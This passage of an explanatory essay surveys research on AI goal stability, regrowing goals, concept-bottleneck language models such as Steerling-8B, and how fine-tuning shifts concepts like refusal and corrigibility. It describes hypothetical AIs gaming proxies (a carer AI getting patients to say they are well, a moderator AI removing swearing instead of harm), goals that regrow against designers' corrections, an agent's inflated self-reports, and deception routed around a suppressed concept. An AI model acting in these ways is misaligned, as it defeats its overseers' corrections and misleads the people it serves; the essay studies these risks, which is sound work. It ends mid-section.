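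Suppose the carer AI averages 100 concepts of a good life, and 30 of them, such as "content" and "comfortable", come to depend on what people say. It again has 100 units of effort for a hundred people. If it cures 20 of them, who then also say they are well, it scores 20. If it gets all hundred to say they are well, it scores 30, although 70 of the concepts are still intact. Getting someone to say they are well takes a fifth of the effort of curing them, so it becomes the better use of effort once it satisfies more than a fifth of the concepts. The majority rule would block this plan, because it satisfies only 30 concepts. The AI would then need a plan that also satisfied 21 of the other 70, which is harder to find, but a capable optimiser is good at finding such plans.

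Sotala answered Vadim that few people learned as children that dopamine drips are wrong, yet most reject them at once, so learning the ordinary cases must teach enough structure to cover some very strange ones. Vadim thought people almost certainly have other information to draw on, some of it innate. Sotala's example still shows that a learner can generalise this far. Whether an AI would generalise in the same direction depends on how much of the human learner its designers have copied.

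### Four ways a goal can change

Loosemore asks how an AI could be clever enough to be unstoppable and still mistake smiley faces for human happiness. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), reply that the AI can't apply its full intelligence to the question if goals written by people control how it uses that intelligence. They see Loosemore's proposal as a variant of their own explanation for why human values are fairly stable, and they describe the drawbacks of that stability.

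Their chapter distinguishes four kinds of goal change. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the kind closest to referent drift, the agent's interpretation of the world changes, as when someone decides that cows are pets and deserve the same protection. The other two kinds are deliberate. An agent can hack its motivation by editing its reward system to make its goals easier to reach, or hack its representations so that it perceives success where there is none. For example, an agent that values fluffy rabbits might hack its representations by simulating rabbits, because real ones need food and space.

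| Kind of change | If designers hard-code the goal | If value spreads by association |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Prevented | Likely |
| Representation drift | Possibly catastrophic | Much reduced |
| Motivation hacking | Less likely, if the agent judges plans by its present goals | A serious risk |
| Representation hacking | Less likely, if the goal's definition excludes simulations | Hard to avoid |

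The two columns differ because of how people acquire new goals. Whatever reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding in its own right, which is how people come to want money. The neuroscientist Read Montague called this ability to acquire goals our "superpower". It also leads people to redecorate and collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry, so a designer may prefer an agent without it. Such an agent would keep a fixed goal and, for every decision, work out the whole chain of consequences leading to that goal. But if a concept in the goal shifts, the agent has no other values to restrain it.

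Herd and colleagues borrow an example from Pärnpuu's thesis to show how association helps. A Christian helps the poor because God commands it and obedience leads to heaven. When she loses her faith, she goes on helping and finds a new justification in moral philosophy or ordinary decency. Helping had acquired value of its own through its long association with her central goal, and it kept that value when the central goal lost its referent. If she had instead worked out the value of helping from its consequences each time, it would now be zero, because those consequences lead to a heaven she no longer believes in.

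Association alone may not preserve the value of helping for long. Under the simplest textbook rule for learning values, each unrewarded occasion might remove a tenth of what remains. Helping would then keep about 35 per cent of its value after ten such occasions and about 0.5 per cent after fifty. The former believer needs something to replenish that value, such as other people's gratitude or her other convictions. A designer who relies on association therefore has to ensure that the AI has many values and that they support one another.

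The carer AI would come to value things that go with the woman's health, such as her eating breakfast, ringing her daughter and sleeping through the night. If its concept of "well" then shifted, valuing these things would keep its behaviour roughly as intended. But her saying that she is well also predicts her health, so the AI would come to value that in the same way. The process that protects the goal from representation drift would therefore also turn this stand-in for her health into a goal.

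The trade-off also applies to hacking. Someone offered a device that would keep her in ecstasy for life, with pauses to eat, would accept if she added up her future reward. If she judged the offer by her present goals, she would refuse, because she would stop pursuing them. An AI could also judge options by its present goals, but it would have to predict the state of the world that each option leads to, and Herd and colleagues think doing this for every passing thought might be too slow. They suggest a hybrid that selects thoughts by quick learned values and actions by full prediction. This would limit the damage from hacking, but the goal itself would still be either hard-coded or spread by association.

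They lean towards the human-like design, partly on the generous assumption that most people are arguably benevolent enough to use great power well. But Sotala raises the possibility that many people behave well because others reward and punish them, and would act quite differently if nobody could. The chapter tests neither design, and its authors say their analysis allows no certain conclusion.

### Goals that grow back

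In July 2026, Ben Goertzel, whose team develops Hyperon, a software framework for general AI, considered how much damage a value could survive if it needs other parts of the mind to replenish it. His *Goals That Grow Back* begins by imagining that the sentence stating an AI's goal is deleted. A language model that had the goal only in its prompt would stop pursuing it. A person who lost the part of the brain that held "be honest" would, he thinks, probably grow it back, because honesty also lives in her habits, her relationships and her memories of how lies have hurt her.

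He says that a system *possesses* a goal if its ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair would regenerate a roughly equivalent goal after such a deletion. The new goal has to control behaviour, not just restore the wording. In mathematical terms, having the goal is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after a disturbance.

To make this measurable, he defines a distance that works like a dial. It reads zero when the goal is fully connected to memory and action, and rises as connections break. The system possesses the goal if two conditions hold:

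- its ordinary operation brings the reading down
- damage raises the reading only in proportion to the amount of damage, so that no small injury sends the system far off course.

One natural choice for the reading is the expected time to recover.

An AI that rewrites itself will suffer wear and make deliberate changes while it is still repairing earlier damage. Goertzel's result for this case depends on whether, between self-modifications, repair lowers the dial by more than the next change and its accompanying damage will raise it. As a simplified example, suppose the goal is lost when the dial reaches 100. Each self-modification adds 10 points, and repair removes 9 before the next one. The dial reads 10 after the first change, 11 after the second and 100 after the ninety-first, although no change looks worse than the others. If repair removed 10 points each time, the reading would never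 exceed 10. Doubling the repair time would remove 18 points, so the system could safely make changes almost twice as large.

A checkpoint, which he calls the gate, runs this comparison before each deliberate change. It may approve a change when the value is healthy and refuse the same change while the system is still recovering. The gate also needs what he calls the weave, the web of memories and links from which a value can regrow. Without the weave, forgetting and corrupted memory would gradually erode the value, even if the gate worked perfectly. The gate is still necessary because even a perfect weave can fail after one oversized modification. Repair also competes with the system's other work for computing resources, so an attacker could destroy a value by depriving repair of those resources, without changing the goal itself. Goertzel therefore wants repair to have a guaranteed minimum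 share of them.

Representation drift is harder for this scheme than forgetting. When learning replaces the structures that a value is attached to, the repair rules no longer specify where to reattach it. Goertzel requires each such change to come with a map from the old structure to the new one, like the one programmers write when they reorganise a database. Programmers can do this because they know both layouts. Writing such a map for an ontology that an AI has just invented is the problem de Blanc tried to solve, and a wrong map would let the repair rules attach the goal firmly to the wrong thing.

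Goertzel's theorems cover systems that satisfy his conditions, and he says the proofs are in a longer technical paper. The theorems are meant for software that already exists, his OmegaClaw agents, which combine a language model with a long-term memory stored as a graph. He explains how to give each core value its own region of that graph, with repair rules and a dial. He had no measurements when he wrote, but said that experiments would follow "soon" and that one agent with one such value would provide the first measured figure for how much damage a value can withstand. His statement that OmegaClaw agents can possess goals is therefore a judgement about their architecture.

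By early December 2026, no one seems to have followed up with a published test of a regrown goal. In his follow-up post *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written soon afterwards, Goertzel says his team does not yet have the set of cognitive tests it needs, and he reports no experiments on damaged goals. On 28 November, Gorbachev wrote in *Compound Agents Agenda* that it was still far from clear what "self" today's agents would preserve, and that there were few experiments.

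An agent may also be unable to read its own dial. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an OmegaClaw agent that had recorded seven beliefs about itself as honestly as it could. By its own account, five were inflated and its self-audit caught none of them. A colleague's challenge exposed the problem, though the agent's messages differ on whether he caught all five or only two. Each belief looked sound within its own context, but there were contradictions between contexts. This is one anecdote, told largely by the agent, but it suggests that a dial that counts broken links could miss those the agent hasn't noticed. The agent proposed scheduled audits that run whether or not it notices a problem, and Goertzel added them to the paper on machine honesty that the two had been discussing. The dial would probably need scheduled audits too.

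### Which goal grows back

A ball returns to the bottom of a bowl, but people don't think of that as its goal. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) cites this example from Francis Heylighen, who treats goals as attractors but only in systems that need a constant flow of energy to keep going. Goertzel's requirement that the goal control behaviour also excludes the ball. A system could meet both conditions and still have a goal its designer didn't intend.

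One of Goertzel's checks helps with this. Repair may start from whichever memories survive, so he requires that the system end up with a value that makes it behave the same way, whatever the order of repair. If two orders produce different values, the system never held one definite value. Suppose the carer AI could rebuild its goal from either doctors' reports or conversations with patients. The reports would produce a goal about health and the conversations a goal about words, so the check would reveal the ambiguity before any damage occurred. But if all its memories came from conversations, every order of repair would lead to the same wrong goal, and the AI would pass the check.

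A reader of the post raised a more serious objection, which is that the dial measures any movement away from the current attractor, whether that movement is damage or a justified correction. The gate has the same limitation because it compares only the size of a change, not its content, with the system's capacity for repair. Suppose the carer AI's designers discover that it values what patients say, and they replace that goal with health. The memories and links that supported the old goal are still there, the dial rises, and repair restores the old goal. In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, by contrast, the programmers' correction would have counted as evidence about what the goal should have been. Another reader pointed out that repairing one value may also damage others, so a system with many values may have no single healthy state to return to.

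A small experiment published a few months before Goertzel's post suggests that the objection is more than theoretical. *Layered Mutability* (2026) restored an agent's original description of itself after a change, but the agent kept behaving in the way the restoration was supposed to end. The result is preliminary, because the experiment used one family of models, a handful of hand-built tasks and changes to text and memory only. Still, the behaviour outlasted the sentence that described it. Goertzel hopes good values will persist in roughly this way, but here the experimenters were trying to remove the behaviour.

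Goertzel does not want goals frozen. He says that at 18 he expected never to have children, and he now has five. In his follow-up post, he leaves it to people to revise a system's motives. Revising the carer AI's motives would mean resetting the dial's zero to health and removing or relabelling every memory from which the AI could recover the old goal. The better the designers had made the AI at recovering its goals, the more of those memories they would have to find.

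## Language models with concepts built in as named parts

A designer can reserve a slot in the network for each chosen concept, such as "harm" or "medicine", before training starts. The designer then uses labelled examples to train each slot to respond to its own concept, while the rest of the network learns whatever else it needs. This gives the designer a single place to check each concept, which is not possible for a value that can regrow from many memories. Oskin's penalty also fixed a network's axes in advance, but the concept each axis carried depended on how training went, not on labelled examples.

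The most developed case is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

### Why somebody has to supply the names

In a disentangled representation, a change in one factor of the world, such as an object's colour, changes only one number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can reliably find such a representation from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

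Suppose patients vary in health and talkativeness, two independent factors that each follow the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each depends on both health and talkativeness. This new pair can generate the same data as the original factors, so a method that uses only the data can't determine which pair is real.

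This same rotation broke the carer AI's goal, and the theorem extends it to factors that don't follow a bell curve. We can convert each factor's percentiles to a bell curve, mix the results and convert back. A patient at the 90th percentile for health and the 50th for talkativeness is then at the 82nd percentile on both new factors.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the standard measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

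The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a method can exploit. In a video, for instance, most things stay the same from one frame to the next. With independent component analysis, Nelson and colleagues could narrow the remaining freedom to little more than the order and signs of the axes. A designer who wants to load a value has to know the order and signs, which labels can supply.

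### From bottlenecks to routed gradients

Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, first estimate a list of concepts that people have labelled and then work out an answer from those estimates alone. A model that identifies birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape and derive the species from a weighted sum of the two. A person can correct a wrong estimate and see how the answer changes. Researchers who extended the idea to models that generate images or text found that no fixed list could describe everything in the data, so they added a second, unlabelled channel for whatever the list leaves out.

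Another method controls which part of a network learns from which data. Training sends error signals, called gradients, backwards through the network to adjust its weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block those signals for chosen data everywhere except in a chosen part of the network, without changing the network's forward computation. In one test, they trained an agent in a simple grid world to reach two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, and routed the two behaviours to separate modules. They could then steer the agent towards diamonds by deleting the ghost module, even when they had labelled only 1 per cent of the training data.

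Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed every occurrence of the word "California" to a single number in the states passed between layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that number were variants of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida", although nobody had routed those other states there. The researchers call this absorption. It helps anyone who wants to delete a dangerous skill, because the deleted part will also contain related material that nobody labelled. But it is a problem if the number defines a goal, because training determines what else the number covers. An AI that maximised the "California" number could do so with text about Oregon.

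### How a prediction passes through the concepts

Like other language models, Steerling-8B turns a text into hidden states, each a list of 4,096 numbers for one token (a word or part of a word). A final layer then turns each hidden state, h, into a score for every token the model might write. Between the two, Guide Labs inserted a concept module, which works as follows:

1. A small network reads h and gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1.
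2. Each known concept has an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The module multiplies every embedding by its concept's activation and adds up the results, which gives the known part, k̂.
3. A second small network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels, and this gives the unknown part, û.
4. Whatever the concepts fail to account for becomes the remainder, ε = h − k̂ − û.

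The final layer receives the sum of the three parts. Because that layer is linear, the score for any token y splits exactly:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the layer's list of weights for that token. If the word "penalty" scores 6, for example, 4 might come from "football", −1 from "criminal law", 2 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder. Each embedding here is a parameter that the model itself uses to write the word, whereas researchers can only estimate a concept's direction in an ordinary trained model.

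Three extra penalties in training give the parts their roles. The first compares the known activations with the labels. The labels apply to passages rather than single tokens, so the module treats a concept as present if at least one token expresses it. For example, two tokens with activations of 0.5 give the passage an activation of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The second penalty trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out. The third discourages linear correlation between the known and unknown parts.

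This protects the slots against rotation for as long as labelled training continues. If the activation for "harm" moved to another slot, it would stop matching its labels, and training would correct it. The carer AI lacked this protection because nothing in its training depended on the goal's readout.

However, the bottleneck does not limit what the final layer of the finished model receives, because adding the remainder back restores h exactly. Guide Labs randomly dropped some of the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. Removing it entirely would have created a true bottleneck, but in a trial with a smaller model this lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, from about 36 to 31 per cent.

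Madsen and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the finished base model's predictions to its concepts. Their measure divides the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts by the total. In the "penalty" example, the known part contributes 3, the unknown part 2 and the remainder 1, so the result is 5/6, or 83 per cent. The result would be the same if the known part contributed nothing and the unknown part 5. A designer therefore can't tell from the 88 per cent how far the model relies on named concepts.

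### Labels for a trillion tokens

People could not label that much text by hand, so Guide Labs used language models. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had Mistral Small, an open model, describe each passage with short tags. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. Mistral Small then named the resulting concepts. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled about 11 billion passages.

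Of the 33,732 labels, about 33,600 concern content. The rest cover tone, demographic references and alignment, and only eight concern alignment. They came from a fixed list instead of the clusters.

The quality is good enough for a rough index. Mistral Small gave the assigned concepts an average of 2.94 out of 5 for how clearly they appeared in new passages, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The same model had written the tags and the names, but people who checked small samples at earlier stages gave slightly higher ratings than it did. In a separate study, nine people looked at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They recognised a concept in 55 per cent of their responses and found only noise in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison, people rated the language model's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

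### What the structure costs and how well it steers

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent, with a mean of 57.8. Those models had used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, so the concept module can't explain all of the difference. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. On a partly different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent, against a mean of 45.4 for five comparable models.

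Smaller models provide a cleaner comparison, because Madsen and colleagues trained them both with and without the module. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. It makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. Its large share of the smallest models makes the improvement with size look steeper than it probably is, as the paper acknowledges.

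In the same small models, the concepts matched their labels better and overlapped less with the unknown part as computing power increased. In the main training run, however, the overlap rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, which the researchers had no reason to expect from the small trials. Changes to the next stage of training reduced the overlap from 1.91 to 1.55 on the researchers' scale, but it rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

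A user steers the model by adding a concept's embedding to the model's hidden states. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts and had a language model give the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
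| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first two rows also come from the pretrained model. At that stage, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered toward them, because the model's training had not included injected concepts. The researchers then trained it on about 400 million tokens, some with injected concepts, to activate the right slot and write words typical of the concept. Steering improved, but overall it was still no better than describing the concept in a prompt had been. Steering expresses concepts more strongly than prompting does, but the text is less fluent.

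Subtracting a concept's embedding can also raise the scores of unrelated words. When the researchers subtracted the embedding for academic publishing, the scores of words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because those words' weights pointed opposite to the embedding. The researchers now reduce only the scores of words that the concept would raise.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, suggest a deeper reason to doubt that a concept has one reliable direction. They studied directions for 50 concepts in four ordinary language models and found that a direction's effect depends on the context. The effect is weak if later layers barely react to the direction, or if the concept's words were already unlikely at that point. If the direction aligns poorly with how the model represents the concept in that context, adding it can even suppress the concept. Shafran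 and Geva found their directions after training, whereas Steerling-8B's are built in. But only the last step in Steerling-8B is exactly linear, and users inject the embedding several layers before the concept module, so the layers in between can alter its effect.

### Leakage: accurate labels and a different referent

A slot leaks when it carries information that its label doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" slot that also encodes gender. The model's figure for how much the slot contributed to an answer would be correct, but the slot's name would be misleading.

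Suppose a website's AI has a slot for "harm", meaning that a post encourages people to injure themselves. The AI also has to predict which posts the moderators will remove. They remove harmful posts and any post that contains swearing. At first the slot's value is 0.9 for harmful posts and 0.1 for all others. Further training can then improve the predictions by adding a little information about swearing to the slot.

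| Post | Slot before | Slot after | Labelled harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with swearing | 0.9 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Harmful, no swearing | 0.9 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Harmless, with swearing | 0.1 | 0.25 | No |
| Harmless, no swearing | 0.1 | 0.05 | No |

If a slot value above 0.5 counts as harmful, the slot matches every label both before and after the leak. Suppose the AI's goal is to reduce the slot's total over 400 posts, 100 of each kind. Removing the swearing from a post takes 1 unit of effort, making a harmful post harmless takes 10, and the AI has 100 units. Before the leak, it would fix ten harmful posts and lower the total by 8. After the leak, fixing ten harmful posts still lowers the total by 8 at most, but removing the swearing from a hundred harmless posts lowers it by 20, so the AI will do that and leave every harmful post as it is.

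The AI now works to reduce a mixture of harm and swearing instead of harm alone, although the slot's name and accuracy haven't changed. Swearing is the easier of the two to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) likewise notes that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee an effective bottleneck.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

A common measure, which *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, compares how much the slot reveals about the task with how much the true concept does:

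leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the slot's value, c is the true concept and y is the task's answer. I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. If the four kinds of post are equally common, knowing whether a post is harmful reduces the uncertainty about whether moderators will remove it by 38 per cent. Knowing the leaky slot's value eliminates that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

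*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures surplus accuracy instead. Someone who knew only whether each post was harmful could predict at most 75 per cent of the moderators' decisions correctly. An AI that used only the leaky slot could predict all of them, and the extra 25 points are evidence that the slot carries information about something besides harm. The paper exempts models with a side channel, which can legitimately beat the limit. Steerling-8B has two, the unknown concepts and the remainder, so we would learn little about it from this test.

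*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about their images, and then retrains the model. If the retrained model can still classify images, its slots must be carrying something other than the labelled concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage on this test or a second one. An older design leaked strongly because its final layer could read the class from the exact values of the activations, as the moderators' AI does.

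A low score can be misleading. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists energy-based models as one remedy for leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the first measure for one such model and got 0.002, compared with 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 and 0.108 for two more elaborate designs. But the energy-based model scored well because it predicted the answer from the image instead of its concepts, so nothing leaked through the slots.

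Rounding each slot to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the moderation example, since swearing would no longer affect the total. Some designs do this, but rounding also discards the model's uncertainty. A less drastic approach keeps the exact values and penalises surplus information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines the goal for such a penalty as a slot that contains everything about its concept and nothing else. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested two penalties based on this idea, and both consistently reduced leakage on three image data sets and in every design tested. Those data sets have far fewer concepts than Steerling-8B, so the result doesn't show whether the penalties would work at that scale.

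Steerling-8B has some protection against concepts carrying extra information. Each slot passes on only one number, and the penalty for mismatched labels pushes that number towards 0 or 1. Early in training, Guide Labs also gave the final layer the labelled concepts instead of the model's own estimates, so the model had less opportunity to encode extra information in those estimates. It phased this out before training ended, because nobody can supply labels when the model is in use.

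The penalty on overlap between known and unknown concepts doesn't help much here because, during pretraining, it adjusts only the unknown concepts. If the "harm" slot already carries information about swearing, the penalty trains the unknown concepts not to repeat that information but leaves the slot unchanged. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report might not reveal the leak either.

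### Whether "harm" means harm in new cases

Even if a slot has no leakage, we can compare it with its labels only on the cases someone labelled. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a symbol together with the set of objects it applies to, and call a translation between a model's symbols and ours sound if it preserves that set. They point out that agreement on the training examples doesn't guarantee agreement on others, and that checking every possible input is infeasible. A ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

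They therefore propose to check a model's reasoning over its concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, so a person could check them all. This works if the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer and each slot correctly represents the concept it is named after. The second condition is in doubt when a model applies "harm" to a new case. People can therefore use the method to verify what a model does with its concept of harm, but they have to assume that the concept is the right one.

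A more basic limitation of using Steerling-8B's labels as goals is that they describe what a passage is about. A note that a patient has injured her hip and a note on how to prevent such injuries could both get the same label. The later training for steering ties labels more closely to wording, because it rewards the model for producing words that are unusually common in passages with a given label. An AI told to keep such a "harm" slot low would have a reason to avoid the subject of harm, even when it should warn someone. This is the same problem as the diamond maximizer's webcam, but with text instead of pictures.

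The slots may suit a monitor that flags passages for people to read, since a false alarm about a safety leaflet does little damage. To use a slot in a goal, a designer would need labels that record whether anyone was actually harmed. Someone would have to check each case, and the slot could learn any systematic mistakes they made.

The library of concepts is fixed before training, so it has no slot for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. The labels don't determine whether the "harm" slot will absorb it, as the "California" number absorbed Oregon, or whether it will end up among the unknown concepts.

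### What the unnamed concepts can carry

The unknown concepts outnumber the known ones three to one. Each unknown concept has its own embedding, so researchers can inspect and steer it. But after training they have to work out what it represents, with the same uncertainty as when interpreting an ordinary model.

To save memory, Guide Labs also confined all 101,196 unknown embeddings to a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. The embeddings therefore overlap heavily, and much of what they can't represent goes into the remainder. In a small trial, this restriction lowered the concepts' share of each prediction from about 90 to 80 per cent.

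The penalty on overlap detects only linear correlation, so the unknown part can still carry information about a named concept. Suppose the named concept is a plan's effect on someone, which is equally likely to be −1 (harm), 0 (nothing) or 1 (benefit), and an unknown concept holds the square of that number. The correlation between them is zero, yet the unknown concept shows which plans affect the person. The model could combine it with other clues to work out which of those plans do harm.

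The concept module also comes after all 32 of the model's layers, so any planning in those layers uses ordinary hidden states without named parts. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. Their method shows which concepts contributed to a word's score, and these may be quite different from the model's reasons for pursuing a plan.

If a designer suppresses the named concept "deception", the model becomes less likely to write words such as "trick" and "fraud". It can still produce lies, because most lies contain no such words, and the information needed for a lie can reach the final layer through the unknown concepts or the remainder. The designer could test for this by removing the known part and training a probe to recognise deception from the unknown concepts and the remainder. If the probe succeeded, the model would have a route to deceptive text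 that bypasses the named concept, although the test wouldn't show whether the model uses it.

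## What further training does to a language model's concepts

In most language models, training puts the concept of "harm" wherever it is useful for prediction, not in a place reserved for it. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, solve maths problems or write code. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how this further training affects concepts a model already has.

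Suppose a hospital's AI represents harm along some direction in its activation space. Fine-tuning could move that direction. It could also change the AI's behaviour, so that it stops warning people about dangerous doses. Or it could change what the concept covers, so that injuries which appear years later no longer count as harm. Only this last change alters the concept's referent. To detect it, someone would have to test the concept on cases whose true answers they know from another source, both before and after fine-tuning. The studies so far measure directions and behaviour, and a direction can move without changing the concept's referent, as the carer AI's did.

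### How researchers find a concept direction

To find a model's direction for refusal, researchers give it one set of requests that it should refuse and another that it should answer. They record its internal state at the end of each request, average the states in each set and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average for the requests the model should refuse, and μ₋ is the average for the others. Dividing v by its length gives the direction. Anything that varies equally in both sets, such as the topic, mostly cancels out.

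The difference between two sets of examples includes every feature that varies between them, not only the one a researcher wants. Before its rotation, the carer AI's state was the pair (w, s), where w is 1 if a woman is well, s is 1 if she says she is well, and each is otherwise 0. If a researcher subtracts the state for ill women who say they are ill, (0, 0), from the state for well women who say they are well, (1, 1), she gets (1, 1), which mixes health equally with what the women say. To get health alone, (1, 0), she has to subtract the state for ill women who say they are well, (0, 1), instead.

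Researchers can compare directions before and after training in two ways. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions measures rotation, and is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. The separation ratio divides the new length of v by the old length, so a ratio below 1 means the two averages have moved closer together. This table applies both measures to the carer AI's direction for health.

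| Change to the carer AI | New v | Cosine with the old direction | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Encoding rotates by 30 degrees | (0.87, −0.5) | 0.87 | 1 |
| First unit's values halve | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

The separation ratio doesn't detect the rotation that ruined the carer AI's goal. It also doesn't account for how widely the individual states are spread around their averages. If the distance between the averages and the spread around them both halve, the ratio falls to 0.5, although the two sets are as easy to tell apart as before.

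A low cosine similarity between a concept's directions before and after further training can also mislead, because the direction can change when the researcher uses different examples, even if the model stays the same. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared directions derived from seven types of prompt in a Llama 2 model. Different prompt types gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but those directions steered the model about equally well.

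A concept's direction also varies with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models and found that a concept's direction rotates substantially while the model is assembling the concept. One way of averaging the results gives a cosine of 0.34, or about 70 degrees, between the directions at the start and end of this process. Comparisons before and after training should therefore use the same layer. However, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer where researchers find the refusal direction. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, the original model's refusal direction still worked in the new layer, and building it into the weights there cut the success score of a standard automated attack from 31 to 4.

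Measured drift also depends on what researchers compare. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that a model's raw internal states kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the original states throughout fine-tuning, while the similarity between the features that a sparse autoencoder found in those states fell as low as 0.557. One possible reason is that all the states share a large component that has little to do with any particular concept. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the shared 10 they would be at right angles.

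### Seven concepts before and after task training

Elcock, Shen and colleagues compared the effects of different kinds of training in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026). They took four Qwen and Llama models that already followed instructions, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them on maths problems or programming tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a reference solution token by token. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes 16 attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

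Neither task concerns safety or honesty, but the models' behavior still changed. Elcock and colleagues tested 15 aspects of this behavior, including truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests, making 60 comparisons with the original models. They treated differences of five percentage points or less as unimportant.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
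| Comparisons that shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Comparisons equivalent to the original | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

The changes from supervised fine-tuning ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, with about as many gains as losses. All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in the 8-billion-parameter model, and two were improvements.

The researchers then measured the separation ratio for seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with a user whatever the evidence), stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AIs. They measured each concept at the layer where its examples were easiest to tell apart. Supervised fine-tuning compressed several of the concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, which changed markedly. Stereotyping and coordination stayed fairly stable. Reinforcement learning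 largely preserved the separation of all seven, though their directions may still have rotated.

The change in a concept's separation was related to the change in the matching behaviour:

| Concept | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 |
| Refusal | 0.81 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 |
| Stereotyping | 0.69 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 |
| Coordination | 0.57 |

All seven correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. Based on the squared correlations, the change in separation is associated with about 90 per cent of the variation in behaviour for power-seeking and a third for coordination.

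Elcock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such measurements to monitor training. This seems promising, but developers would first have to learn how to interpret them. The correlation was negative for power-seeking and sycophancy, whereas it was positive for the other five behaviours. The researchers think that these two directions may encode the absence of the behaviour, or that the behaviour's score may be reversed.

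The correlations also don't show that a loss of separation causes a change in behaviour, because more forceful training could cause both. Many of the data points aren't independent, since they are checkpoints from only one training run for each combination of model, method and task. A causal test would restore a concept's separation without training the behaviour itself, then check whether the behaviour returned. Some behaviours, including sycophancy in one example, got worse early in supervised fine-tuning and later partly recovered, while the internal states kept moving further from the original model's, so behaviour may not always follow separation.

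### Why reinforcement learning moved the models less

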